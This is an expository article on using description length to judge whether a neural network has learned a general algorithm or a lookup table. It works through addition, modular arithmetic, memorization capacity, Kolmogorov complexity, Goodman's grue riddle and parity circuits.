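# Description length as a test of generality: comparing a neural network explanation with a lookup table over the same inputs

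## What the comparison between an explanation and a lookup table asks

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. Researchers can use it to investigate whether a trained neural network has learned a general rule or only stored many answers. A rule for adding two numbers is the same length whether the numbers stop at ten or at a million, while a list of all the sums gets longer with every number added. So if an explanation of how a network adds stays short as the list grows, that is some evidence that the network follows a rule. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as an explanation and how to measure its length.

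### Networks, components and explanations

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the text "226 − 68 =", into an output, such as a score for every word or number that could follow. It converts the input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers that multiply and add them. The fixed numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which training sets through many small adjustments that reduce the error on examples. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the layers contain attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single position. An MLP consists of neurons, each of which produces one number, its activation. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, often across many neurons.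 A component is any of these parts that an explanation names.

Anyone can inspect all of these numbers, but nobody can tell how the network adds just by reading its weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work this out, as a search for explanations that follow a causal chain from input to output, through parts that really exist inside the model, and that an experiment could refute. An explanation in this sense is a statement of how a network computes its outputs on a stated set of inputs, called its covered inputs or domain. It must be precise enough to check against the network.

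Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reproduces what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish agreement in the outputs alone from a stricter standard, which also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations layer by layer. The stricter standard matters here because a short description of the task is nearly always available, while the test needs a short description of how the network does the task. For example, if a network has stored every sum up to 99 + 99, the sentence "it adds the two numbers" is very short and predicts all of its outputs, but it is false as an account of the mechanism. Accepting it would mean mistaking a stored list for a general algorithm.

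### Three ways to get the answers right

The simplest possibility is a lookup table, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes as a list that pairs inputs with outputs, so that the system retrieves an answer without computing it. Any function with finitely many inputs can be written as a table, so correct answers on a finite test cannot by themselves rule one out. But a table only covers the inputs it lists. A multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12, for example, has no entry for 13 × 12.

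A general algorithm is a single procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind, whatever the input's size. Column addition is a familiar example.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanism between the two, a "bag of heuristics" in which many narrow rules each cover some inputs and together produce the answer. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron that activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the two numbers and add small contributions, which together favor 158. None of these rules can subtract on its own. To test whether a chosen set of components accounts for the model's answers, Nikankin and colleagues hold every other component at its average activation. They then measure faithfulness, on a scale from 0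 to 1, as how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains.

A network may use both heuristics and exact computation, as *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out. This is one reason to prefer a measured description length to a yes-or-no label, since a length can fall anywhere between the extremes.

### Bits, codes and the two-part code

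A bit is a single choice between 0 and 1. A code assigns each possible message its own string of bits, so that a reader who knows the code can recover the message. The simplest code for M possible messages numbers them and writes each number in binary, which takes log₂ M bits, so 8 messages need 3 bits each and 1,024 need 10. When M is not a power of two, log₂ M is not a whole number, but Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, ignores the rounding because it hardly matters over a long message. He does require people to choose the code before they see the data, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can let the single digit 1 stand for whatever turned up, which makes the lengths meaningless. Even when people choose beforehand, the number of bits depends on the description language they choose.

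The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, treats learning as compression. Its oldest form is the two-part code. To send some data D, the sender first states a hypothesis H and then whatever the receiver still needs in order to rebuild D exactly:

L(D, H) = L(H) + L(D | H)

Grünwald gives the example of a table of heights and the times that objects took to fall from them. The sender can give the coefficients of Newton's formula, the heights, and the small deviations of the measured times from the predicted ones, instead of copying out each measured time. A better formula leaves smaller deviations. A formula with many extra terms may leave almost none, but it takes longer to state, so the extra terms are worth including only if they reduce the combined length of the formula and the deviations.

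For a network, the data are its outputs on the covered inputs and the hypothesis is an explanation E. Four quantities follow:

- L(E), the length of the explanation in bits.
- The residual, L(D | E), which is the number of bits that correct the explanation wherever it does not match the network.
- T(N), the length of a lookup table over the same inputs, where the range parameter N sets how many inputs there are.
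- The growth curve, which plots a description length against the number of covered inputs.

The residual keeps vague explanations from winning. "The output is always 7" is admirably short, and almost every output then needs a correction.

The comparison includes a growth curve because a saving at one size can mislead. Grünwald compares three long sequences of 0s and 1s. The first repeats 0001, and a program that prints n digits of it needs only about log n bits, nearly all of them to state n. Its curve is the only one of the three that flattens, because its rule determines every digit. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin and almost certainly does not compress at all. The third has about four 0s for every 1, and a suitable code shortens it to roughly 0.72n bits. This code saves bits at every length, but the description still grows in proportion to the data because the regularity is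 only statistical and each digit still requires some bits.

Researchers sometimes count components instead of bits. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish conciseness, the length of an explanation in bits, from parsimony, the number of entities it refers to. Counting components is much easier, but it gives a complex component the same weight as a trivial one.

### Adding two numbers

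Take the task of adding two whole numbers, each from 0 to N − 1. There are N² pairs. The sums run from 0 to 2N − 2, so there are 2N − 1 possible answers and each entry takes log₂(2N − 1) bits. If the table goes through the pairs in a fixed order it need not list them, and its length is

T(N) = N² log₂(2N − 1)

In English, the procedure might read: "Write the numbers one above the other, right-aligned. Starting from the right, add the two digits in each column and the carry, which starts at 0. Write the last digit of the result below; carry 1 if the result exceeds 9, otherwise 0. Treat a missing digit as 0. Stop when no digits or carry remain." That is 299 characters, or 2,392 bits at 8 bits per character. The reader must also know the hundred one-digit sums, which make up the table for N = 10 and add another 425 bits. Stating N takes about 2 log₂ N + 1 bits in a simple code for whole numbers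 that Grünwald describes.

| N | Pairs covered | Plain table (bits) | Procedure, digit sums and N (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 425 | 2,824 |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 76,000 | 2,831 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 11 million | 2,838 |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | about 1.4 billion | 2,844 |

At N = 10 the table is much shorter than the general algorithm, and it stays shorter until N reaches 23. The algorithm is therefore the worse description of one-digit sums alone. By N = 1,000 the table is nearly 3,900 times as long as the algorithm.

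These figures assume that the procedure matches the network on every pair. If the network instead departs from it on one pair in a hundred, there are 100 exceptions at N = 100. Each takes about 21 bits to record, 13 for the pair and 8 for the network's actual output, so the residual is about 2,100 bits. At N = 1,000, the same rate gives 10,000 exceptions and a residual of about 309,000 bits. The whole description is still about 35 times shorter than the table, but it now grows with the number of inputs, even though the rule inside it stays the same.

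The curve for a bag of heuristics is less predictable. If the network relies on bands of results 30 numbers wide, such as 150 to 180, it needs seven bands to cover all the sums at N = 100 and 67 at N = 1,000. The number of bands grows about tenfold while the number of pairs grows a hundredfold. But other rules must still pick out the answer inside each band, and a network might use wider bands for larger numbers, so the true slope has to be measured.

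The hypothesis under test is that the description of a general algorithm stays nearly flat as N grows, that of a table grows with the number of inputs, and that of a bag of heuristics lies somewhere between. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns almost the same contrast into a definition: a system memorizes if its description length grows with the number of its outputs, and knows if the length stays fixed while the outputs multiply without limit. His example is multiplication, with about 700 bits for a 10 × 10 table, 70,000 for a 100 × 100 table, and 800 for the small table plus the rules of long multiplication. (He allows 7 bits per entry throughout. The larger products need about 13, so the big table is really worse than he makes it.)

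Choi's criterion is stricter than "nearly flat". An adder circuit, which uses logic gates to add two binary numbers, needs roughly twice as many gates when the number of digits doubles, so Choi says it computes addition without knowing it. Yet going from N = 1,000 to N = 1,000,000 only doubles the number of binary digits, so the circuit roughly doubles in size while the table grows almost two-million-fold. Compared with the table, the adder looks very much like a general algorithm. It is better to decide early how much growth still counts as nearly flat.

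### Why length has to matter

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network has at least one explanation, so having one is not in itself an achievement. What they call the "straightforward explanation" traces every step of the network's computation from a given input x to the output y. This trace is exact and amounts to a formal proof that the network turns x into y, but it is useless as an account of what the network has learned. Covering N² inputs takes N² traces, which together make a lookup table that also includes every intermediate step and is therefore far longer than a plain one.

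A cleverer trivial explanation lists the network's weights once and adds instructions for running it. Its length does not grow with N. For a model with eight billion weights, the size of the Llama model that Nikankin and colleagues examine most closely, the list takes 128 billion bits at 16 bits per weight, more than 11,000 times the length of the table of sums at N = 1,000. A flat curve is therefore not enough unless it also lies below the table's. The table would become longer than this list of weights only near N = 86,000, and a network that still added every pair correctly at that range could not be storing a plain list of the sums. Choi measures a network by the total size of its weights. By that measure every trained network has a flat curve, so the test depends entirely on whether the outputs stay correct as the range widens.

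Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, also does not count a full listing of a network's matrices as an informative algorithm. He requires an algorithm to be much smaller than the program that implements it, and to grow more slowly than the program does. He shows that the share of programs with such an algorithm approaches zero as programs get larger. Trained networks are not randomly drawn programs, so this result does not establish how often they have such algorithms, but it does mean that nobody should expect a short explanation by default. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for systematic understanding, so on that account finding a short explanation is not enough.

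Applying an explanation to a wider range of inputs tests a prediction that can fail. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), it is hard to ask for more than an accurate causal account when the set of inputs is fixed. But someone who claims that a network has a general algorithm for judging sameness should expect that algorithm to work on new kinds of object. If it does not, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness at best represents sameness within a limited domain.

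The test then runs in this order:

1. State the inputs that the explanation covers and the range parameter N that sets their number.
2. Compute the size of the lookup table over those inputs.
3. Fix the description language before measuring anything in it.
4. Measure the explanation, check it against the network, and add the residual.
5. Raise N and repeat the measurement, to get a growth curve.
6. Judge the curve against the table's, and ask what besides a general algorithm could have produced it.

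## Stating the inputs covered and computing the size of the lookup table

The size of the lookup table depends on which inputs it covers, how much of each output it records, how much weight each input carries, and how many mistakes it may contain. The tester has to make these four choices before measuring an explanation, because changing one afterward can turn a failure into a success.

### Four choices that set the baseline

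The covered inputs are often a small part of what a network accepts. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, train small transformers on division modulo a prime p, where a / b is the number that, when multiplied by b, leaves the same remainder as a on division by p. Each input is a sequence of four symbols: a, the division sign, b and the equals sign. With p = 113 there are 115 symbols and about 175 million possible sequences, but only 12,656 of them are proper divisions. An explanation of how the network divides covers only those 12,656 sequences, so the lookup table should cover the same ones. A table over all 175 million would be nearly 14,000 times as long, and almost any explanation would be short by comparison.

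The next choice is how much of the output to record. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, train networks to add two numbers modulo 59, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. For each of the 59² = 3,481 pairs, the network gives every possible answer a score, and the highest score wins. A table of the winning answers takes 3,481 × log₂ 59 bits, or about 20,500. A table of all 205,379 scores takes about 6.6 million bits at 32 bits each. Zhong and colleagues found two mechanisms that give the same answers with different scores, so a tester needs the longer table to tell them apart from their outputs. In one of the mechanisms, the score of the right answer depends on the difference between the two inputs.

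How much a network's errors matter depends on how the inputs are weighted. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers that report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. Gross and colleagues weight them equally and score a network by the share it gets right, which averages 99.92% over 151 trained networks. Equal weighting makes small numbers almost irrelevant to the score. The part of the network that copies the largest number to the output can go wrong for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 has all four numbers in that range. The same fault could matter a great deal if most inputs in actual use were small.

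The allowed error matters even more in this case. An accuracy of 99.92% means about 13,400 wrong answers. If these follow no pattern, recording where they occur and what the network outputs instead takes about 238,000 bits, in addition to the bits needed for the rule "report the largest number". A tester who requires agreement on only 99.9% of sequences can leave out those 238,000 bits.

Both domains are small enough for a tester to run the network on every input and measure the residual exactly. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four because that was the longest length they could check in full. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues tested one step of their account by listing the MLP's outputs for every pair. Such a list shows whether the claim is true of those 3,481 pairs, but not how the MLP computes the outputs.

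### Making the table fair

A plain table lists every answer in full. This makes the table longer than necessary, so the explanation looks better than it is when the two are compared.

Symmetry is one way to shrink the table. Since a + b equals b + a, the table for addition modulo 59 needs only 1,770 of its 3,481 entries, or about 10,400 bits. The table for the largest of four numbers needs only 766,480 of its 16.8 million entries because the order of the numbers doesn't matter, which reduces it from about 100 million bits to 4.6 million.

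Networks can make this saving too, which is a good reason to grant it to the table. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small transformers to memorize invented facts that link a subject to an object. When every fact also held in reverse, as "a is a sibling of b" does, a narrower network was enough, at least from 360 facts upward. (The advantage disappeared when they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, so a network does not always find it.)

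Stating a default answer and listing only the exceptions also shortens the table. Suppose a network computes whether two numbers modulo 59 are equal. The plain table has one bit per pair, or 3,481 bits. But only 59 of the answers are "yes", and about 440 bits are enough to specify how many exceptions there are and which pairs they are. An explanation of 1,000 bits would be much shorter than the plain table but more than twice as long as the table of exceptions, which is the fair comparison.

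Even when no single answer dominates, giving shorter codes to more frequent answers can shrink the table. The number 63 is the largest in about 6% of all sequences of four numbers, while 0 is the largest in only one sequence. Codes fitted to these frequencies cut the average entry from 6 bits to about 5.1. Combined with symmetry, they reduce the table to about 3.9 million bits. They don't shrink the table for addition modulo 59, because every answer occurs 59 times.

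For ordinary addition, using both symmetry and frequency shrinks the table of sums up to 999 + 999 from about 11 million bits to 5.3 million. The table still grows slightly faster than the square of N, so using a fair table mostly affects conclusions drawn at a single size.

A tester can compress the lookup table too far. In the table for addition modulo 59, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. A tester could store the first row in about 350 bits and add an instruction to shift it, but that instruction describes modular addition, so the table would become a rival explanation. A reasonable policy is to allow any compression that a general-purpose code could achieve without information about the task, plus any symmetries that the tester declares in advance.

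### Why a random table does not shrink

If an explanation turns out much shorter than the fair table, could that be luck? A counting argument gives the odds. Take all the tables that need K bits. There are 2^K of them, and suppose that each is equally likely. A description that saves more than c bits has at most K − c − 1 bits, and the number of strings that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(K−c−1) = 2^(K−c) − 1

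Each string describes at most one table, so fewer than 2^(K−c) of the 2^K tables can be shortened by more than c bits. That is less than one table in 2^c. For example, fewer than one in a million tables can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

The bound covers every description in the language at once, so a tester can search through any number of candidate explanations without weakening it, as long as the language is fixed beforehand. However, a large saving shows only that the outputs have some regularity, which is already expected of a network trained to add. A bag of heuristics can produce that regularity as well as an algorithm can.

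*Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) applies this counting argument to transformers. If each of n inputs can have any of T labels, there are Tⁿ ways to label them. A transformer with P weights, each written to a fixed precision, has a finite number of possible settings. If there are fewer settings than labelings, the transformer cannot produce some of the labelings, whatever its weights. The paper proves that at least one labeling needs n ln T / 6q weights or more, where q sets the precision, whether or not the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. P weights of b bits each cannot represent every possible table if a table takes more than P × b bits to write out.

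### The network's own weights as a second baseline

A list of the network's weights is also a complete explanation, so it serves as a second baseline. A useful explanation should be shorter than both the weights and the lookup table.

For addition modulo 59, the lookup table sets a stricter limit on an explanation's length than the network's weights do. The standard network in Zhong and colleagues has one layer and a width of 128, which gives about 212,600 weights, or 6.8 million bits at 32 bits each. An explanation of a million bits would be far shorter than the weights but still nearly 50 times as long as a plain list of the answers. The explanation needs to be shorter than the fair table, which takes 10,400 bits.

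A network of this size has ample room to store the answers, so its size cannot rule out memorization. Better evidence is that Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs and kept only the runs that got all of the remaining 20% right. Symmetry weakens this evidence somewhat, since a network that had stored 2 + 5 could use it to answer 5 + 2. But about 150 of the roughly 700 held-out pairs have no mirror image in the training set, so stored training answers would not cover them.

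By contrast, the network for the maximum of four has 8,320 weights, or 266,240 bits. The plain table is 378 times as long and the fair one about 15 times as long. We can therefore tell, without looking inside the network, that it cannot be storing its answers one by one, though it could still be using many narrow rules.

Because the network's weights already take fewer bits than the lookup table here, being shorter than the table is too easy a test for an explanation. A million-bit explanation would pass easily, yet it would be nearly four times as long as the network it explains. Getting below the weights' 266,240 bits is harder. If the tester requires an exact match, corrections take up 238,000 bits, leaving only about 28,000 for the explanation itself.

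### How much a network can store

A network cannot use all 32 bits of each weight for storage, so its raw size overstates what it could memorize. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the usable part by training transformers on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. Each sequence had 64 symbols drawn from a set of 2,048, and so carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They enlarged the dataset until the number of bits the trained model saved in encoding it stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight. The average was 3.51 for training with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision raised it by less than 10%.

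Morris and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to store the data. Basareh and colleagues give good reason to take that possibility seriously. They searched thoroughly over training settings, with up to 40,000 passes through the data, for the smallest transformer that could memorize every fact in a set. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, they measured between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, they needed larger networks, and the difference in size grew with the number of facts.

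The result also depends on which weights are counted. At 49,920 facts, 99% of the weights were in the embedding table, which holds a separate list of numbers for each subject, object and relation. Researchers often exclude the embeddings, but that would leave only 4,617 weights here, and each would have to hold about 150 bits, which is more than a 32-bit number can store. A tester who wants to rule out memorization therefore has to count all the weights.

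Song and Ye used the same kind of measurement to ask how large a network must be to memorize a modular-division training set. They train on half of the p(p − 1) divisions and take the cost of storing the answers as

½ p(p − 1) log₂(p + 2) bits

since the network chooses among p + 2 symbols. For p = 113 this is about 43,300 bits. In their own set-up, random data gave a capacity of only 0.785 bits per weight, so they estimate that a network needs about 55,000 weights to hold the list. At 3.6 bits per weight it would need 12,000. Capacity is evidently a property of the network together with its training, and a figure from one set-up may be several times off in another.

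The table below applies both rates to the two worked cases.

| Bits | Addition modulo 59 | Maximum of four |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | about 20,500 | about 100 million |
| Fair table | about 10,400 | about 3.9 million |
| Weights at 32 bits each | about 6.8 million | 266,240 |
| Storage at the rate of Morris and colleagues | about 765,000 | about 30,000 |
| Storage at the rate of Song and Ye | about 167,000 | about 6,500 |

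Neither conclusion depends on which rate is right, because the addition network could hold its table many times over and the other network could not hold its table even using every bit of every weight. The measured rates matter for cases between these two. For a model with eight billion 16-bit weights, the plain table of sums outgrows the weights near N = 86,000. At 3.6 bits per weight, it would outgrow the model's storage near N = 42,000, but that estimate rests on a lower bound, and better training could overturn it. The fair table does not outgrow the weights until about N = 120,000, so proving that such a model is not storing its sums, even in shortened form, requires correct answers up to roughly that range.

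A network large enough to memorize the list has not necessarily done so. For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that scored nearly perfectly on both training and held-out divisions had slightly fewer weights than Song and Ye estimate the list requires, which suggests that they had learned something more compact. Somewhat larger networks had room for the whole list, but they also generalized immediately. Grokking, in which a network first fits its training data and gets the held-out cases right only later, appeared in every run only at still larger sizes.

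Song and Ye explain this by speed. They timed how long networks took to fit random labels and how long they took to generalize on division. Larger networks fit random labels much faster. Across ten primes, the size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing closely tracked the size at which consistent grokking began, although grokking began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. Morris and colleagues had found that models trained on ordinary text began to generalize only once the data exceeded their capacity. The division results show that this does not always hold, so spare capacity is poor evidence of memorization.

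### How far trained weights can be compressed

The weights are a fair baseline only after someone has tried to shorten them too. A good way to do this is to look for the simplest set of weights that keeps the network's error within a stated tolerance. A larger tolerance gives a smaller estimate of their length, so this baseline also depends on the error allowed. Running the weights file through a compression program works poorly. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) explains that the result mostly measures the noise in the weights, because noise does not compress.

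Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, do this by rounding each weight to one of a small set of evenly spaced values. They find the smallest set that raises the loss, the error measure used in training, by no more than 0.5. If the maximum-of-four network kept its accuracy with 16 values per weight, for example, each weight would take 4 bits and the baseline would drop from 266,240 bits to about 33,000. Many explanations that are shorter than the raw weights would be longer than this new baseline.

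Urdshals and colleagues connect this kind of compression to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same behavior. Its main quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Near a trained network, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the network's own shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. The larger this volume, the less precisely the weights need to be specified, and each halving of ε adds about λ bits to their description. In a model with d weights and no redundancy, λ is d/2, but it is smaller in neural networks because some changes to the weights barely affect the output.

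They also prove that, for n data points, there is a two-part code only about λ log n longer than the best possible code. A network with a smaller λ has a shorter description. They tested Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, comparing estimates of λ with the number of values each weight needed after rounding. Over much of training, the two rose together in a nearly straight line. This is encouraging, but both tend to increase during training, which may explain some of the agreement.

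If memorizing uses more of the weights than following a rule, λ should fall when a network stops memorizing. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, look for this in two-layer networks trained on modular addition. They derive formulas that give the memorizing solution a higher λ than the generalizing one, even when both fit the training data almost perfectly. Their estimates of λ during training also track when the networks begin to generalize. So a fall in λ, with the training loss about equally low before and after, counts as evidence against memorization, and a tester can look for it without an explanation of the mechanism.

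We cannot yet use λ to calculate a number of bits to compare with the size of a table. Urdshals and colleagues estimate λ in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of weights. If these values were right, a few hundred extra bits would be enough to specify a large language model twice as closely. They consider the values unrealistic and sensitive to the estimator's settings, and use them only to compare one model with itself at different stages of training.

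## Why the choice of description language can change the verdict

Describing the column-addition procedure and its digit sums in English takes about 2,800 bits, so a table of sums is the shorter description until N reaches 23. In a language with a single 24-bit word for column addition, the table would be shorter only until N reaches 4. The network and its answers are the same in both cases, and only the choice of which operations have short names differs.

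### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, treat a description language A as any computable rule that turns strings of bits, called programs, into outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x in that language is the length of the shortest program that outputs x:

K_A(x) = min { |p| : A(p) = x }

Here |p| is the number of bits in the program p. If x is the full table of a network's answers, no explanation written in A that reproduces the table can be shorter than K_A(x), counting the residual. The shortest program may work differently from the network, so the tester has to check faithfulness separately.

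A language is universal if it can run the programs of every other language once it has instructions for doing so. General-purpose programming languages are universal if we ignore limits on memory. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) uses LISP as its example.

Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently proved the invariance theorem in the 1960s. It limits how much the choice of language can matter. For a universal language U and any language A, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

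K_U(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c

The proof numbers every language and has U read each program in two parts. The first part is a row of e zeros followed by a 1, which selects language number e, and the second is a string p, which U runs as a program in that language. If A is language number e, putting this first part in front of the shortest program for x in A gives a program for x in U that is e + 1 bits longer, so c = e + 1 works for every x. If A is also universal, the same argument works in the other direction, and the two complexities never differ by more than a constant. For two real programming languages, this constant is roughly the length of an interpreter for one written in the other.

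Under the theorem, switching languages does not change how fast description length grows with N, as long as both languages are universal and stay the same as N rises. Suppose a second language needs 1,000 extra bits to state the addition procedure and none to state the table. The table is then shorter than the procedure until N = 26 instead of N = 23. With 100,000 extra bits, it is shorter until N = 115. The extra bits add the same amount to the procedure's length at every N, so the table still eventually becomes longer.

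### Why the theorem helps little on a finite domain

The theorem guarantees that a constant exists, but not that it is small. According to *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), the complexities per symbol that two fixed universal machines assign to a sequence converge as the sequence grows. But if we choose the sequence first, we can find two machines whose complexities for it differ by as much as we like.

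Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. He takes a string of a million random bits and defines a universal computer that outputs this string when its program is the single bit 0. When the program starts with 1, the computer drops that bit and runs the rest as an ordinary universal computer would.

A description language rigged like Müller's can also make a lookup table short. Addition modulo 59 has a fixed set of 3,481 input pairs, and its fair table takes about 10,400 bits. In the rigged language, the whole table takes one bit. Every other description gets only one bit longer, so the language would look normal to anyone who tried it on something else.

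A language could also have a symbol that means "this network" and stands for all of its weights. The explanation is then one symbol long and matches the network exactly, however large N gets. A network that had memorized every answer could have its own symbol and an equally short explanation, so length no longer measures generality. The invariance theorem still holds, but its constant now has to include the bits needed to specify the weights. For the network that adds modulo 59, the weights take about 6.8 million bits, more than 600 times the length of the fair table.

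Nobody would seriously propose such a language, and choosing the language before training the network rules it out. But languages chosen in good faith also give different description lengths. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Kolmogorov's guess from 1965 that lengths in reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* has a single value for practical purposes. A difference of a few hundred bits matters little against a table of 10,400 bits, but it can decide a comparison with the 425-bit table of one-digit sums.

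Delahaye and Zenil (2008) argue in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* that the constants for programming languages vary so widely that they matter a great deal in practice. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the dependence on the machine a fundamental problem for short sequences.

### Grue and the choice of primitive terms

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" shows why it is hard to spot a rigged language by how complicated its basic terms are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines an object as "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. "Bleen" swaps the two colors. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after t.

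"Green" seems simpler than "grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a time. But someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" has to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. The two sets of definitions have the same form, so we cannot use their form to decide which words are simpler.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates how Kolmogorov complexity depends on the description language. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" universal machine, which has different primitive operations, the sequence that switches to ones has the shorter program.

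We can build the same riddle for arithmetic. Let "plinus" mean adding two numbers if both are below 100 and subtracting the second from the first otherwise. Let "minlus" mean subtracting the second from the first if both are below 100 and adding them otherwise. At N = 100, "it adds" and "it plinuses" fit an adding network equally well. In a language whose basic operations are plinus and minlus, "it plinuses" is the shorter explanation, because plinus is a single word and addition has to be defined with a condition about the number 100. A tester who used that language and stopped at N = 100 would prefer "it plinuses" and so expect the network to fail to add larger numbers.

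Raising N to 1,000 settles this case. Now 99% of the pairs include a number of 100 or more, so if the network still adds, the plinus explanation needs corrections almost everywhere. But another version of plinus could switch at 1,000. Widening the range can never eliminate every version, because there is always one that switches just beyond the largest number tested.

Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. By that standard, we should prefer languages built from familiar operations such as addition and comparison. This is sensible, but familiarity depends on human habits, and a trained network may rely on operations that nobody has named.

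Another answer is to question the symmetry between the two vocabularies. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that Goodman's riddle depends on this symmetry being perfect, and that this dependence defeats what is new in the riddle. For networks, the symmetry usually breaks down once we look inside. A network that computes plinus must somehow detect that a number has reached 100, and a tester can search for the components that do this.

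The cognitive scientists He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, make a related point about "quus". This is Saul Kripke's operation that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. They observe that computing quus requires an internal state that sums of small numbers never reach. They also prove two results:

- If a learner's answers depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, such as a position or a count, then it has a twin that behaves identically in every situation that training produces and answers differently on some longer input.
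- If its answers depend only on whether things match, together with a finite set of symbols, states and records, then being right on all inputs up to some finite size guarantees that it is right on every input its memory can hold.

This goes further than entrenchment because it concerns the mechanism rather than our vocabulary. But it helps only if the network is of the second kind, and standard transformers do not seem to be. He and Wu report that one transformer reversed 40-symbol strings perfectly but did no better than guessing once the strings reached 50 symbols.

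### Languages that cannot run a translator

The invariance theorem needs a universal language to run the translator. Researchers often describe networks in languages that are not universal, such as lists of neurons, decision trees and circuits without loops. A circuit without loops uses each gate once and then stops, so it cannot interpret programs of arbitrary length. Half of the theorem still holds, so the shortest description in a universal language is at most a constant longer than the shortest list of neurons. But the list of neurons can be longer by any amount, and the difference can grow with the inputs.

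The parity function shows how large this effect can be. It takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the number of 1s is odd.

First, suppose the language only allows an OR of ANDs. Each AND, called a term, requires some inputs to be 1 and others to be 0, and the output is 1 if at least one term is true. To compute parity, every term must mention all n inputs. If a term left one out, flipping that input while the term was true would change the parity but leave the output at 1. So each term is true for exactly one combination of inputs. Half of the 2^n combinations have odd parity, so the formula needs 2^(n−1) terms. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (2022) gives the corresponding proof for an AND of ORs, and *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) proves the OR-of-ANDs bound in the proof-checking language Lean.

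For ten inputs, that makes 512 terms. The formula is a lookup table of the combinations with an odd number of 1s. Stating whether each of the ten inputs is 0 or 1 in each term takes 5,120 bits, while a plain table with one bit per combination takes 1,024. A decision tree is no more compact, because it has to check every input before it answers and so needs 1,024 endpoints.

If we add XOR gates, which output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1, a chain of n − 1 of them computes parity, so ten inputs take nine gates. Without XOR, we can build each of those gates from three AND gates whose inputs and outputs may be inverted. *Lower Bounds for the Size of Nondeterministic Circuits* (2015) proves that 3(n − 1) gates of this kind are the minimum, or 27 for ten inputs. Adding XOR therefore changes how steeply the gate count for parity rises with n, but the growth is linear either way.

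Finally, if the language allows loops, the description can be "Start with 0. Go through the inputs and flip the value at every 1." This works for any number of inputs without getting longer.

| Inputs (n) | Table entries | Terms in an OR of ANDs | Gates without XOR | XOR gates | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 27 | 9 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 57 | 19 | 1 |
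| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 550 billion | 117 | 39 | 1 |

For parity, the OR of ANDs grows in proportion to the number of input combinations covered, as a table does. The XOR circuit grows with the logarithm of that number, and the loop does not grow. A tester who could only write ORs of ANDs would conclude that a network computing parity had memorized its answers.

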